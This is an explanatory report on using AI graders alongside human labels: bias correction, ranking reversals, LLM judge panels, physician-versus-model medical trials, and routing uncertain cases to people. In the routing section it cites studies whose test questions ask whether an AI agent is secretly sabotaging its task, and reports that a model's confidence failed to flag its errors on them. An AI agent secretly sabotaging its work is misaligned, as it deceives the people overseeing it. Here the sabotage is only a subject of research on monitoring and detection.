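The theorem also covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the AI grader's estimated error rates to a plausible range, which adds a small bias but reduces noise. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they treated confident and unsure verdicts separately. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, and they are useful but too small to change the order of magnitude.

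### How a weaker grader can reverse a ranking

Skipping the correction can be much worse than wasting labels. Suppose an AI grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer grades other models against its answers. Each of those models gets the same 80 right, plus some of the other 20.

| Model | Questions really right | Score against the AI grader's key |
| --- | --- | --- |
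| A | 85 | 95 |
| B | 95 | 85 |
| C | 100 | 80 |

Model A gets credit for the 15 wrong answers it shares with the AI grader, while model C loses a point for every question it gets right and the grader gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues proved that the grader always reverses the models' ranking on yes-or-no questions if the models are right wherever the grader is.

Real models come close enough to this pattern to distort rankings. When Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to rank ten leading models, the order was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. By contrast, an artificial grader that was only 60% accurate but made its errors at random kept the ranking almost intact. So for ranking models, whether a grader's errors favor some models matters more than how often it is wrong.

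A sample of gold labels for each model removes the bias, but the AI grader then adds very little. If the evaluated model is right wherever the grader is right, the grader increases the effective number of gold labels by a factor of at most 1.125. Because the bias differs between models, the developer can't measure it once and reuse the result. Even if an AI grader agrees with the gold labels 95% of the time on each model, it could rank two models in the wrong order when their true scores are up to 10 points apart.

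### When people are the cheap proxy

The theorem doesn't require the proxy labels to come from an AI, and Dorner and colleagues mention crowd workers as another case. When graders are less accurate than the model and the true labels come from another source, such as a laboratory test or a proof checker, human labels are the proxy. The factor-two limit and the reversal then apply to them. Graders who mistakenly mark a model's correct answers as wrong will penalise the best models most.

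This example again uses the 90% accurate model, with 100 gold labels and 1,000 answers to grade. The human graders are 75% accurate, the AI grader is 85% accurate, and all errors are independent. The last column shows how many human labels it takes to replace one gold label. The last two rows are compared with using the AI grader alone.

| Cheap labels | 100 gold labels do the work of | Human labels used | Human labels per gold label saved |
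| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One human on every answer | 111 | 1,000 | 94 |
| Majority of five humans on every answer | 152 | 5,000 | 97 |
| AI grader only | 130 | 0 | – |
| AI grader, plus one human on every answer | 156 | 1,000 | 38 |
| AI grader, plus one human where it marks the answer wrong | 155 | 220 | 9 |

On their own, the human graders are poor value unless a gold label costs almost a hundred times as much as a human one. They are more useful alongside the AI grader. Only 39% of the answers the AI grader marks wrong are actually wrong, but this rises to 65% when a human also marks them wrong. The answers the AI grader passes are right 98% of the time, so a human label on those adds almost nothing. The developer can get nearly all the benefit with less than a quarter of the labels by asking people only about the answers the AI grader rejects.

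All of these rates would be worse if people and the AI grader made the same mistakes.

### How good the AI grader has to be

In theory, any correlation above zero helps, but the developer has to estimate λ and the bias from a small sample, which uses up some of the gain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to measure how much remains. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that applies the correction to common statistical tests. At a ρ² of 0.4, the correction made a set of human labels as informative as one about 1.5 times as large, and at 0.6, about 2.3 times as large. Below 0.2, the AI grader wasn't worth using. For yes-or-no labels, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, and a ρ² of 0.2 to about 0.43. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition under comparison, and the software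 requires at least 15.

By the theorem, an AI grader that is no better than the model it grades has a ρ² of at most 0.5. It needs about 0.4 to be clearly useful, so the useful range at the frontier is narrow. The 85% accurate grader has a ρ² of 0.26, which is below that range.

Human labels can be very valuable even when they add little precision, because they reveal bias. Arawjo gives a constructed example in which an app's new plain-writing mode improves its feedback by 1.5 points out of 25. The AI grader gives longer answers higher scores, so it scores the new mode 0.08 points lower than the old one. Its agreement with human labels looks reassuring, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. No number of extra AI scores could remove this bias, but with 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate is an improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

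High agreement can make this problem worse. Arawjo simulated comparisons between conditions that didn't differ, and ran ordinary significance tests on the uncorrected AI scores. With five-point ratings, the tests reported false differences most often when the weighted kappa between the AI grader and people was between 0.8 and 0.9. A likely reason is that a small bias is more likely to reach statistical significance when the grader's scores are less noisy.

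A developer can get most of the gain in precision without the correction formula. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted responses into ten bins by AI score, drew the same fraction of each bin for human labelling, and averaged the human labels. In their main comparisons, adding the best correction of this kind lowered the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. The correction adds little because it uses the same information as the bins. Liu and colleagues also found that scoring each system more precisely didn't always make it easier to pick the best one.

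### How many people 32 AI graders are worth

Adding more AI graders helps less than one would expect, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation between two AI graders' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset, so a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine graders agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent graders. On a second dataset, the best single model was right 84% of the time and the panel 78%.

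Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, expressed the value of a larger panel of LLM judges in human labels. They used three sets of 1,000 language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. They aimed to reproduce how those 100 people were divided, not just the majority answer.

They measured the squared distance between the AI panel's split and the human split, then calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would have the same expected squared error. Suppose people split 60/30/10 between three answers. A single human label has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and m labels have an expected squared error of 0.54/m. If all 32 AI graders choose the majority answer, their split is 100/0/0 and their squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The panel is therefore worth 0.54/0.26,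 or about 2.1 human labels.

By the usual measure, this panel is perfect, since it always picks the majority answer, while a random person does so only 60% of the time. It scores badly on this measure because its answers show none of the disagreement. So a low number doesn't mean that two or three people would be as accurate as the panel. The low number matters for tasks such as judging whether a comment is offensive, where a developer may want to know that 40% of people object.

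On the three sets, the 32 AI graders were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels. On a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 was worth only 1.5. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would never raise the panels for the three language tasks above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 labels.

At Lambert's prices, the 32 AI graders cost less than 32 cents per question, while the human labels they match would cost at least $2.30. But a developer who needs the precision of ten human labels can't get it by adding more AI graders.

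Choosing different models helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best swaps slightly raised the panel's accuracy and made it worth 11% to 33% more human labels. The weaker models helped because their errors overlapped less with the rest of the panel's, and a human grader can help for the same reason.

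### When to stop buying labels

A developer should keep buying human labels as long as the next one's improvement in precision or correction of bias is worth more than its price. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, turned this into a formula for the case where human labels are the gold standard. If the AI scores are calibrated (people pass 70% of the answers that the AI grader scores at 0.7), the share of answers that people should label is

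√( (AI cost / human cost) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ² )

or all of them if this comes to more than one. The table applies the formula to a human label that costs 200 times as much as an AI score. The last two columns compare the result with an evaluation of equal precision that uses only people.

| ρ² | Share of answers people label | Human labels needed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.26 | 12% | 77% | 80% |
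| 0.50 | 7% | 54% | 57% |
| 0.90 | 2.4% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 2% | 3% |

The human share shrinks as the AI grader improves, but it reaches zero only if the AI grader predicts human labels perfectly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this can't happen with preferences, because individual people's choices are noisy.

Collecting labels where the AI grader is least reliable also helps, though the savings vary. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 this way and needed only about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision. However, the expensive labels in that test came from a stronger model, not people. In Kim's calculations, concentrating human ratings on the question types that the AI grader predicts badly saved at most 13%, and barely 2% when the grader's reliability differed only moderately between types.

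The value of added precision depends on the decision. Suppose a developer wants to tell a 90% accurate model from a 92% accurate one, using separate samples. The developer needs about 1,600 gold labels per model to bring the 95% margin of error on the difference down to 2 points. An AI grader with a ρ² of 0.26 reduces this to about 1,200, and a grader that is no better than the models can't reduce it below about 800. If the developer would release the same model regardless of the result, none of these labels help with the decision.

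This calculation changes when the graders themselves are wrong. Suppose a model is 95% accurate, but graders reject some correct answers and pass only 90%. With 100 human labels, the typical total error is about 5.8 points, combining 5 points of bias with 3 points of noise. Another 900 labels from the same graders lower the error only to 5.1 points, because they reduce the noise but not the bias. With 100 labels from an unbiased source, the error would be about 2.2 points, so those labels would be a better purchase than 1,000 from the original graders, even at ten times the price per label.

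## What do studies of experts against models show?

The calculations so far used assumed accuracies for people and models. Medical researchers have measured both, and what happens when a physician works with a model. The physicians in these studies mostly diagnose patients and plan treatments rather than grade AI outputs, so the results apply to graders only indirectly.

To measure what people add, a study needs three arms: experts alone, the model alone, and experts with the model. Many medical trials focus on whether the model helps the experts. For example, in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), physicians given only internet search diagnosed 28% of cases correctly, while those also given a diagnostic model diagnosed 49% correctly.

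A hospital deciding whether to install the model would want to know this result, but it doesn't show whether the physicians added signal. Added signal is the difference in score between experts with the model and the model alone. The same result could occur if the model alone scored 40%, which would mean the physicians improved on it, or 70%, which would mean they rejected many of its correct diagnoses. The difference also depends on how the experts' and model's judgments are combined. In nearly all of these trials the physician makes the final decision, so a physician with useful information could still lower the score by overruling the model too often.

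### Trials with all three arms

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which ran in late 2023. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources.

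Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated benefit of access to GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is still possible. The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only three runs on the six cases. The researchers had also refined its prompt beforehand, while the physicians got no training in prompting. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test why the physicians failed to benefit.

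The same group ran a larger trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, published in a journal in 2025. In it, 92 physicians described how they would manage the patients in five cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. But Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that the physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone.

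*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better way for physicians and the model to work together would help. It reused the 2024 trial's cases and scoring with 70 new physicians and a customised GPT-4. One group saw the model's opinion first. The other answered alone, pasted their answers into the chat, and got back a comparison of the two opinions. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, up from 75% before they consulted the model. GPT-4 alone scored 90% according to the paper's summary and 87% according to its results section. Neither group's score differed significantly from the model's.

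The instructions told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so, and that the physician's answers influenced its "independent" opinion. A developer who shows an AI grader the human label before asking for its judgment could have the same problem.

Eric Horvitz, a co-author on both diagnostic trials, works at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, which makes GPT-4. The scorers didn't know which answers came from the model, which limits how much this connection could have affected the results.

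Two newer studies used stronger models or harder cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians and GPT-5 each proposed three diagnoses for complex kidney cases. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) used 82 reports of rare hormonal disorders and their own model, PULSE, which searches the medical literature.

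| Study | Physicians alone | Physicians with model | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, same cases | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Nephrology trial, correct diagnosis among three | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Huang and colleagues, junior specialists, first diagnosis correct | 35% | 48% to 56% | 57% |

The studies measure different things, so figures can be compared only within a row. In every row, physicians using the model score between physicians alone and the model alone.

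A few individuals were exceptions. Huang and colleagues also let three residents use PULSE from the start of each case, and the best of them scored 62%. That is only four more correct diagnoses than PULSE made, which could easily be luck. A senior specialist working alone scored 66%, and that difference from PULSE could also be due to chance. The assisted groups contained only junior specialists and residents, so the study can't show whether the senior specialist using PULSE would have scored higher than either alone. Some of the study's authors work for SenseTime, an AI company.

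### A ledger of changed answers

Combined scores don't show how many answers the model's help corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. After each answer, the physician saw the choice of an AI assistant called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice, and could then change their own answer.

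The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. This shows that CORA helped the physicians, but we would need CORA's own accuracy to tell whether they improved on it.

CORA was right on 86.4% of the questions in the pool from which Chanda and colleagues sampled. The reported counts of who was right when also make it possible to work out its accuracy on the 736 decisions themselves, which was 87.5%:

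| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

If the physicians had accepted CORA's answer every time, they would have got 644 answers right, 36 more than they did. They avoided 31 of CORA's mistakes but rejected 67 of its right answers. In 61 of those cases they had started out wrong, and in the other six they had agreed with CORA and then changed their minds.

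A physician who makes the final decision improves on the model only by avoiding more of its mistakes than the number of its right answers they reject. Here, only the physician was initially right in 48 cases, and only CORA was right in 171. The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's mistakes, so to match its accuracy they needed to accept its answer in about 85% of the cases where only CORA was right. They accepted it in 64%. The required rate rises as models improve. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which hospitals can run on their own computers. In the same set-up, GPT-5 scored 93% on a larger set of dermatology questions.

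The physicians and CORA also made mistakes on the same questions. Both were initially wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their errors were independent.

The physicians' judgments were still useful. When a physician's final answer differed from CORA's, CORA was wrong at least 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% overall. Their ratings of the cited passages were even more informative. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions, and for 38 questions at least two of them thought that no passage supported CORA's answer. Those 38 questions included 13 of CORA's 24 errors. So the physicians could have helped choose which answers to check again, even though giving them the final decision produced worse results than CORA alone.

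The passages could also mislead physicians. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. This is over-reliance, though the numbers are small and the researchers didn't experimentally vary the quality of the passages. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the improvement may not be due to CORA. Titus Brinker, a co-author, owns a company that develops digital health apps.

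### Physicians and GPT-5.4 on specialist cases

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scored treatment plans by the harm they could cause, whereas exams count every mistake equally. The 100 cases came from questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect patients. For each case, three physicians rated dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from harmful to necessary. A plan loses points for recommending harmful actions and for omitting necessary ones, and a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

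The revised paper includes a trial from April 2026 with 101 physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. Physicians scored significantly higher when allowed to use AI, but those who used it still scored below the best models working alone on the same 100 cases. Some physicians with access to GPT-5.4 never used it. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans.

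Wu and colleagues then calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them. The merged plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's recommendations alone. This would be complementarity, since the physicians had thought of useful things GPT-5.4 hadn't mentioned in those conversations.

This result is weaker evidence that physicians add signal than it seems. Most of the severe errors in the models' plans were omissions, and merging two reasonable plans nearly always reduces omissions. A second model might fill the gaps just as well as a physician. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues found that scores were 2.6 points higher when a model reviewed a different model's work than when it reviewed its own. A fairer test of what physicians add would compare a plan merged from a physician and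 a model with one merged from two models. GPT-5.4 might also have omitted less if the physicians had prompted it more carefully.

The scoring may also have favored the models. Eight language models generated the list of possible actions, and the physicians then checked and rated each action. A physician's good idea earned no points if none of the models had proposed it. The AI grader that compared plans with the list was strict about actions that a plan implied but didn't state, which could penalize physicians who write briefly.

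The AI grader seems reliable. Its average kappa with physicians was 0.80, about the same as the 0.78 between physicians. The grader used Google's Gemini models, and several authors consult for Google or Google DeepMind, but OpenAI's models scored highest whether Gemini or Anthropic's Claude did the grading.

### When does combining people and models help?

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments on human-AI combinations, including many outside medicine. Combinations tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

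A person who couldn't tell which side was right in a disagreement would always end up with a combined accuracy between their own and the model's. In the earlier example, where the model is 90% accurate and the grader 75%, siding with the model in a random half of the disagreements gives a combined accuracy of 82.5%. The result is the same if the person is the 90% accurate one. To do better than both, the person has to tell who is right when they disagree, and people who know more about the task are probably better at that. This could explain the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

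People can also fail by giving the model too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which an AI model distinguished abnormal from normal chest x-rays better than 78% of 227 radiologists. Seeing the model's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they discounted the predictions too heavily.

Later reviews of medical studies are broadly consistent with this. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), which covered 52 studies, found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected, according to a summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Bokov and colleagues cite two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians did better on average with a language model than without one. The benefit varied a lot, and many of the underlying studies had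 a high risk of bias. These results don't show that the clinicians improved on the model.

### From answering to grading

A physician who would have missed a diagnosis may still recognise it as correct when someone else suggests it. So even though physicians do worse than a model at diagnosis, they may be able to grade the model's diagnoses.

The trials depend on physicians being able to judge answers better than their own. Physicians gave GPT-4 its 92% score in the first Goh trial, and that figure would mean little if they couldn't judge such answers. But these graders had much better conditions than the participants. They used a detailed rubric, refined in two rounds of pilot testing. Two of them scored each answer independently, and they discussed any large differences. Even then, their agreement was only moderately high, with a weighted kappa of 0.66. In the trial by Everett and colleagues,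 only the final diagnosis had a predefined right answer, and the rest of the score depended on the graders' opinions.

The dermatology study gives a more direct measurement, because the physicians had to decide whether to accept an answer they had just read. Treated as graders, they accepted 90% of CORA's right answers but corrected only 34% of its wrong ones. Choosing their own answer first probably made them more reluctant to accept CORA's. Graders who read the model's answer first might accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

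Asking graders how sure they are may not reveal which of their verdicts are wrong. In the rare-disease trial by Chen and colleagues, physicians were highly confident in 27% of their wrong diagnoses when they had only internet search, and in 66% when they also had the model. A grader who has read a model's convincing explanation may likewise be confident in a wrong verdict.

The written cases also leave out much of what physicians would use in practice, because somebody has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and summarised them. Goh and colleagues warn that their results therefore don't justify letting a model diagnose patients without a physician. This is less of a problem for grading AI outputs, because graders usually see the same text as the model, so their work is closer to a written case than to a hospital ward.

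A few studies make respondents gather the information themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI help raised physicians' accuracy from 62% to 75%. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested physicians and AI systems separately on 150 simulated consultations in Polish. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 57% of the time. Four general-purpose models scored between 67% and 79%, and Doctorina, a medical AI product, scored 82%. Several authors work for a medical AI company, and the patients were invented, so these numbers may not apply to real clinics.

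The overlap in errors is more informative than the scores. In eight of the 150 cases, all five AI systems missed the reference diagnosis, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case missed it too. These cases may have been very hard, which would mean physicians could have corrected the AI systems on only one of the eight. But the reference diagnoses could also be wrong, as could the reference answers that physicians wrote for other studies.

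Doctorina missed 27 of the reference diagnoses, and at least one of the other four models got 19 of those right. A developer who wants a second opinion could therefore ask another model before paying a physician.

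## Can graders who are less accurate than the model still help?

In most of the medical trials, physicians had the final say on every case, including the many on which the model did better. With confidence-based routing, the developer keeps the AI grader's judgment where the grader is confident and sends only the other cases to people. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations tend to do worse than the AI alone where the AI is better on average, but people who are worse on average may still be better on the cases they receive.

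### Sending the uncertain cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that the Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict was the gold label.

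The AI grader was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained for the task. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and threw out badly formatted outputs, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The grader's label was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of outputs with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs had the verdict "accurate", the label was "accurate" and the confidence was 0.61.

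The human graders were 475 crowd workers, screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web, and each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average. The AI grader was right on 87.7% of the sentences, a single crowd worker on 75.1%, and the majority of the crowd workers on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI grader.)

The AI grader's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences. On those, the AI grader was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human labels for those sentences and the AI labels for the rest raises accuracy by

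share of cases sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those cases) = 14.6% × 10.8 points = 1.6 points

which brings the total to 89.3%. That is a net gain of about 30 correct labels from roughly 1,540 human ratings, or about 50 ratings per correction. By coincidence, the invented example of a 90% accurate model and 75% accurate graders gave the same price. At the crowd workers' pace, each correction took about two hours of work.

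The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably a little too high. The gold labels are a bigger concern because they also came from people, and any mistakes the fact-checkers and crowd workers shared would make the crowd workers look more accurate than they were. Such mistakes are most likely on difficult sentences, and the AI grader was probably unsure about many of those. But the crowd workers weren't experts, and better graders might have added more.

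### When the AI grader is confidently wrong

Routing works only if the AI grader's confidence tracks its accuracy and people don't fail on the same cases it does. Both conditions held here. The AI grader's accuracy fell from about 92% on the sentences it kept to 60.5% on the ones it passed to people, while the human majority's accuracy fell only from about 82% to 71.3%.

Jain and colleagues describe the first condition as calibration, but routing also needs confidence that separates right labels from wrong ones. An AI grader that reports 0.8 confidence on every item and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which items to send to people. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

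Even with good confidence scores, people never see the errors that the AI grader makes confidently. The DeepMind grader made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 would have stayed in the final labels even if the people had been perfect, so routing at this threshold could not have exceeded 93.5%. A higher threshold would send people more of those errors, but also many more correct labels that they might overturn. Running the AI grader more times wouldn't help if it makes the same mistake every time.

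Rishub Jain, first author of the DeepMind study, has since led two studies of routing on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared crowd workers with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents, graduate-level science and deception. They chose the routing thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of those, the crowd workers' majority answer on 49.9%, and the best routing rule on 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain over GPT-5-mini alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish that from luck.

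Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% on questions that require a web search, which are the closest to the DeepMind task. The gain is again 1.6 points, but here it is a net three questions out of 180.

The deception questions, such as whether an AI agent is secretly sabotaging its task, are more worrying. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing GPT-5-mini's confidence, and all had an AUROC of about 0.5 on these questions. On the sabotage questions, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident. People did worse overall on those questions but made different mistakes. They noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing when an agent had allocated the wrong amount of money. So human judgments contained useful information, but the model's confidence didn't help identify which questions to use it on.

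Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied this gap with 3,957 questions from eight datasets on deception, unsafe plans, bias and similar subjects. They define two quantities:

- opportunity = P(human right, AI wrong)
- risk = P(human wrong, AI right)

A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it, beats the better of the two by whichever quantity is smaller.

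A panel of three crowd workers was right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The panel was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and the panel wrong on 15.5% (the risk), so a perfect router would score 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, and pairing of people with a model. Routing was on average 0.3 points worse than the better single source, even though they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each combination. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, evidently too low for routing to help.

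The perfect router's score also overstates the opportunity because it includes luck. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip is right on half of the questions that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is wrong on 34.7% of them, a perfect router choosing between the AI and the coin would gain about 17 percentage points, but nobody could build a router that achieves this. Many of the questions in this study had only two possible answers. The researchers also chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, since there is little to gain where the AI is nearly always right.

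Routing can also use patterns in who tends to be right, instead of confidence. Xu and colleagues had noticed some of these patterns, such as people doing better on questions that take a single web search. Shi and colleagues wrote the patterns into a prompt and had GPT-5.4-mini decide from the question alone who should answer it. On average this was about one point worse than always using the AI, although the difference could be chance. The patterns from one set of tasks didn't carry over to the next.

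A developer can also handle uncertain cases without sending them to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes an AI grader that searches for evidence only when its uncertainty is above a calibrated threshold. Another option is to ask a second model, as in the example of the medical product Doctorina. The results of Shi and colleagues favor adding people over adding a second model. Human errors correlated with a model's errors at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. A perfect router also gained more from adding people than from adding the other model. But random mistakes also lower a correlation, so some of this advantage may be noise that no real router could use.

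### What to show a grader

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI grader could help people on the sentences it was unsure about. It was far from obvious that it could, since people were more accurate than the AI grader on those sentences. They divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI grader's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual graders on the 280 sentences.

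| What graders saw | All 280 sentences | AI grader right | AI grader wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the others in its row.)

Seeing the AI grader's reasoning and verdicts helped graders most when the AI grader was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Many graders over-relied on it, accepting wrong verdicts on sentences they would have judged correctly by themselves. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also caused over-reliance. Quoted evidence helped when the AI grader was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the quotations were often useful even when the AI grader drew the wrong conclusion from them.

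Two of the other displays seem to have had little effect. Search results without selected quotations barely changed accuracy. Graders who saw a debate, with one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't, were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the accuracy of graders with no help. This was a weak form of debate, because the model hadn't been trained to argue both sides and these graders had to read twice as much text as any other group.

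The evidence for over-reliance is much stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts had a p-value below 0.001, while the benefit of quotations had a p-value of 0.023. With nine kinds of help each compared against no help, one result like the latter could easily be luck.

Graders relied too much on the AI even when they were warned about it or offered a bonus for accuracy. The display had warnings in several places that the AI output could be misleading. In a separate experiment, graders could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. When the AI grader was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided graders.

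Later studies mostly agree that showing people an AI's answer makes them less likely to correct it. For the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed crowd workers its two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17 points where the model's own answer was right, but only by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. When the model was wrong, workers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

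Shi and colleagues found that people caught fewer of Sonnet's mistakes when they saw its suggested answers. Without help, a human panel was right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. A panel that saw three suggested answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores, was right on only 20.6% of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the panel with suggestions did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the suggestions made no difference, and would miss that accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong had fallen by nearly half. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the groups, so some of the drop could reflect who was in them.

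In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a PDF document. Those who also saw an AI explanation that recommended a decision relied on the AI more and missed errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), evidence was the most important consideration for people who used an AI fact-checker, whether or not they also saw an explanation. This supports the focus on evidence, though what people consider important doesn't necessarily make them accurate.

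An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests the opposite. People answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, well above the model alone. The group that saw explanations agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers, compared with 62.5% for the other group, and correctly answered 47.5% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 27.5%.

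The difference may arise because LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a careful reader can find the faulty step in an explanation. An explanation of why a factual claim is true relies on facts that the reader has to look up. If this is right, explanations should help graders more with proofs and short pieces of code than with factual claims, but none of these studies tested that directly.

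### Graders who improve with practice

After the ten-group experiment, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quoted evidence, so they could take majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI grader's labels for the other sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided people.

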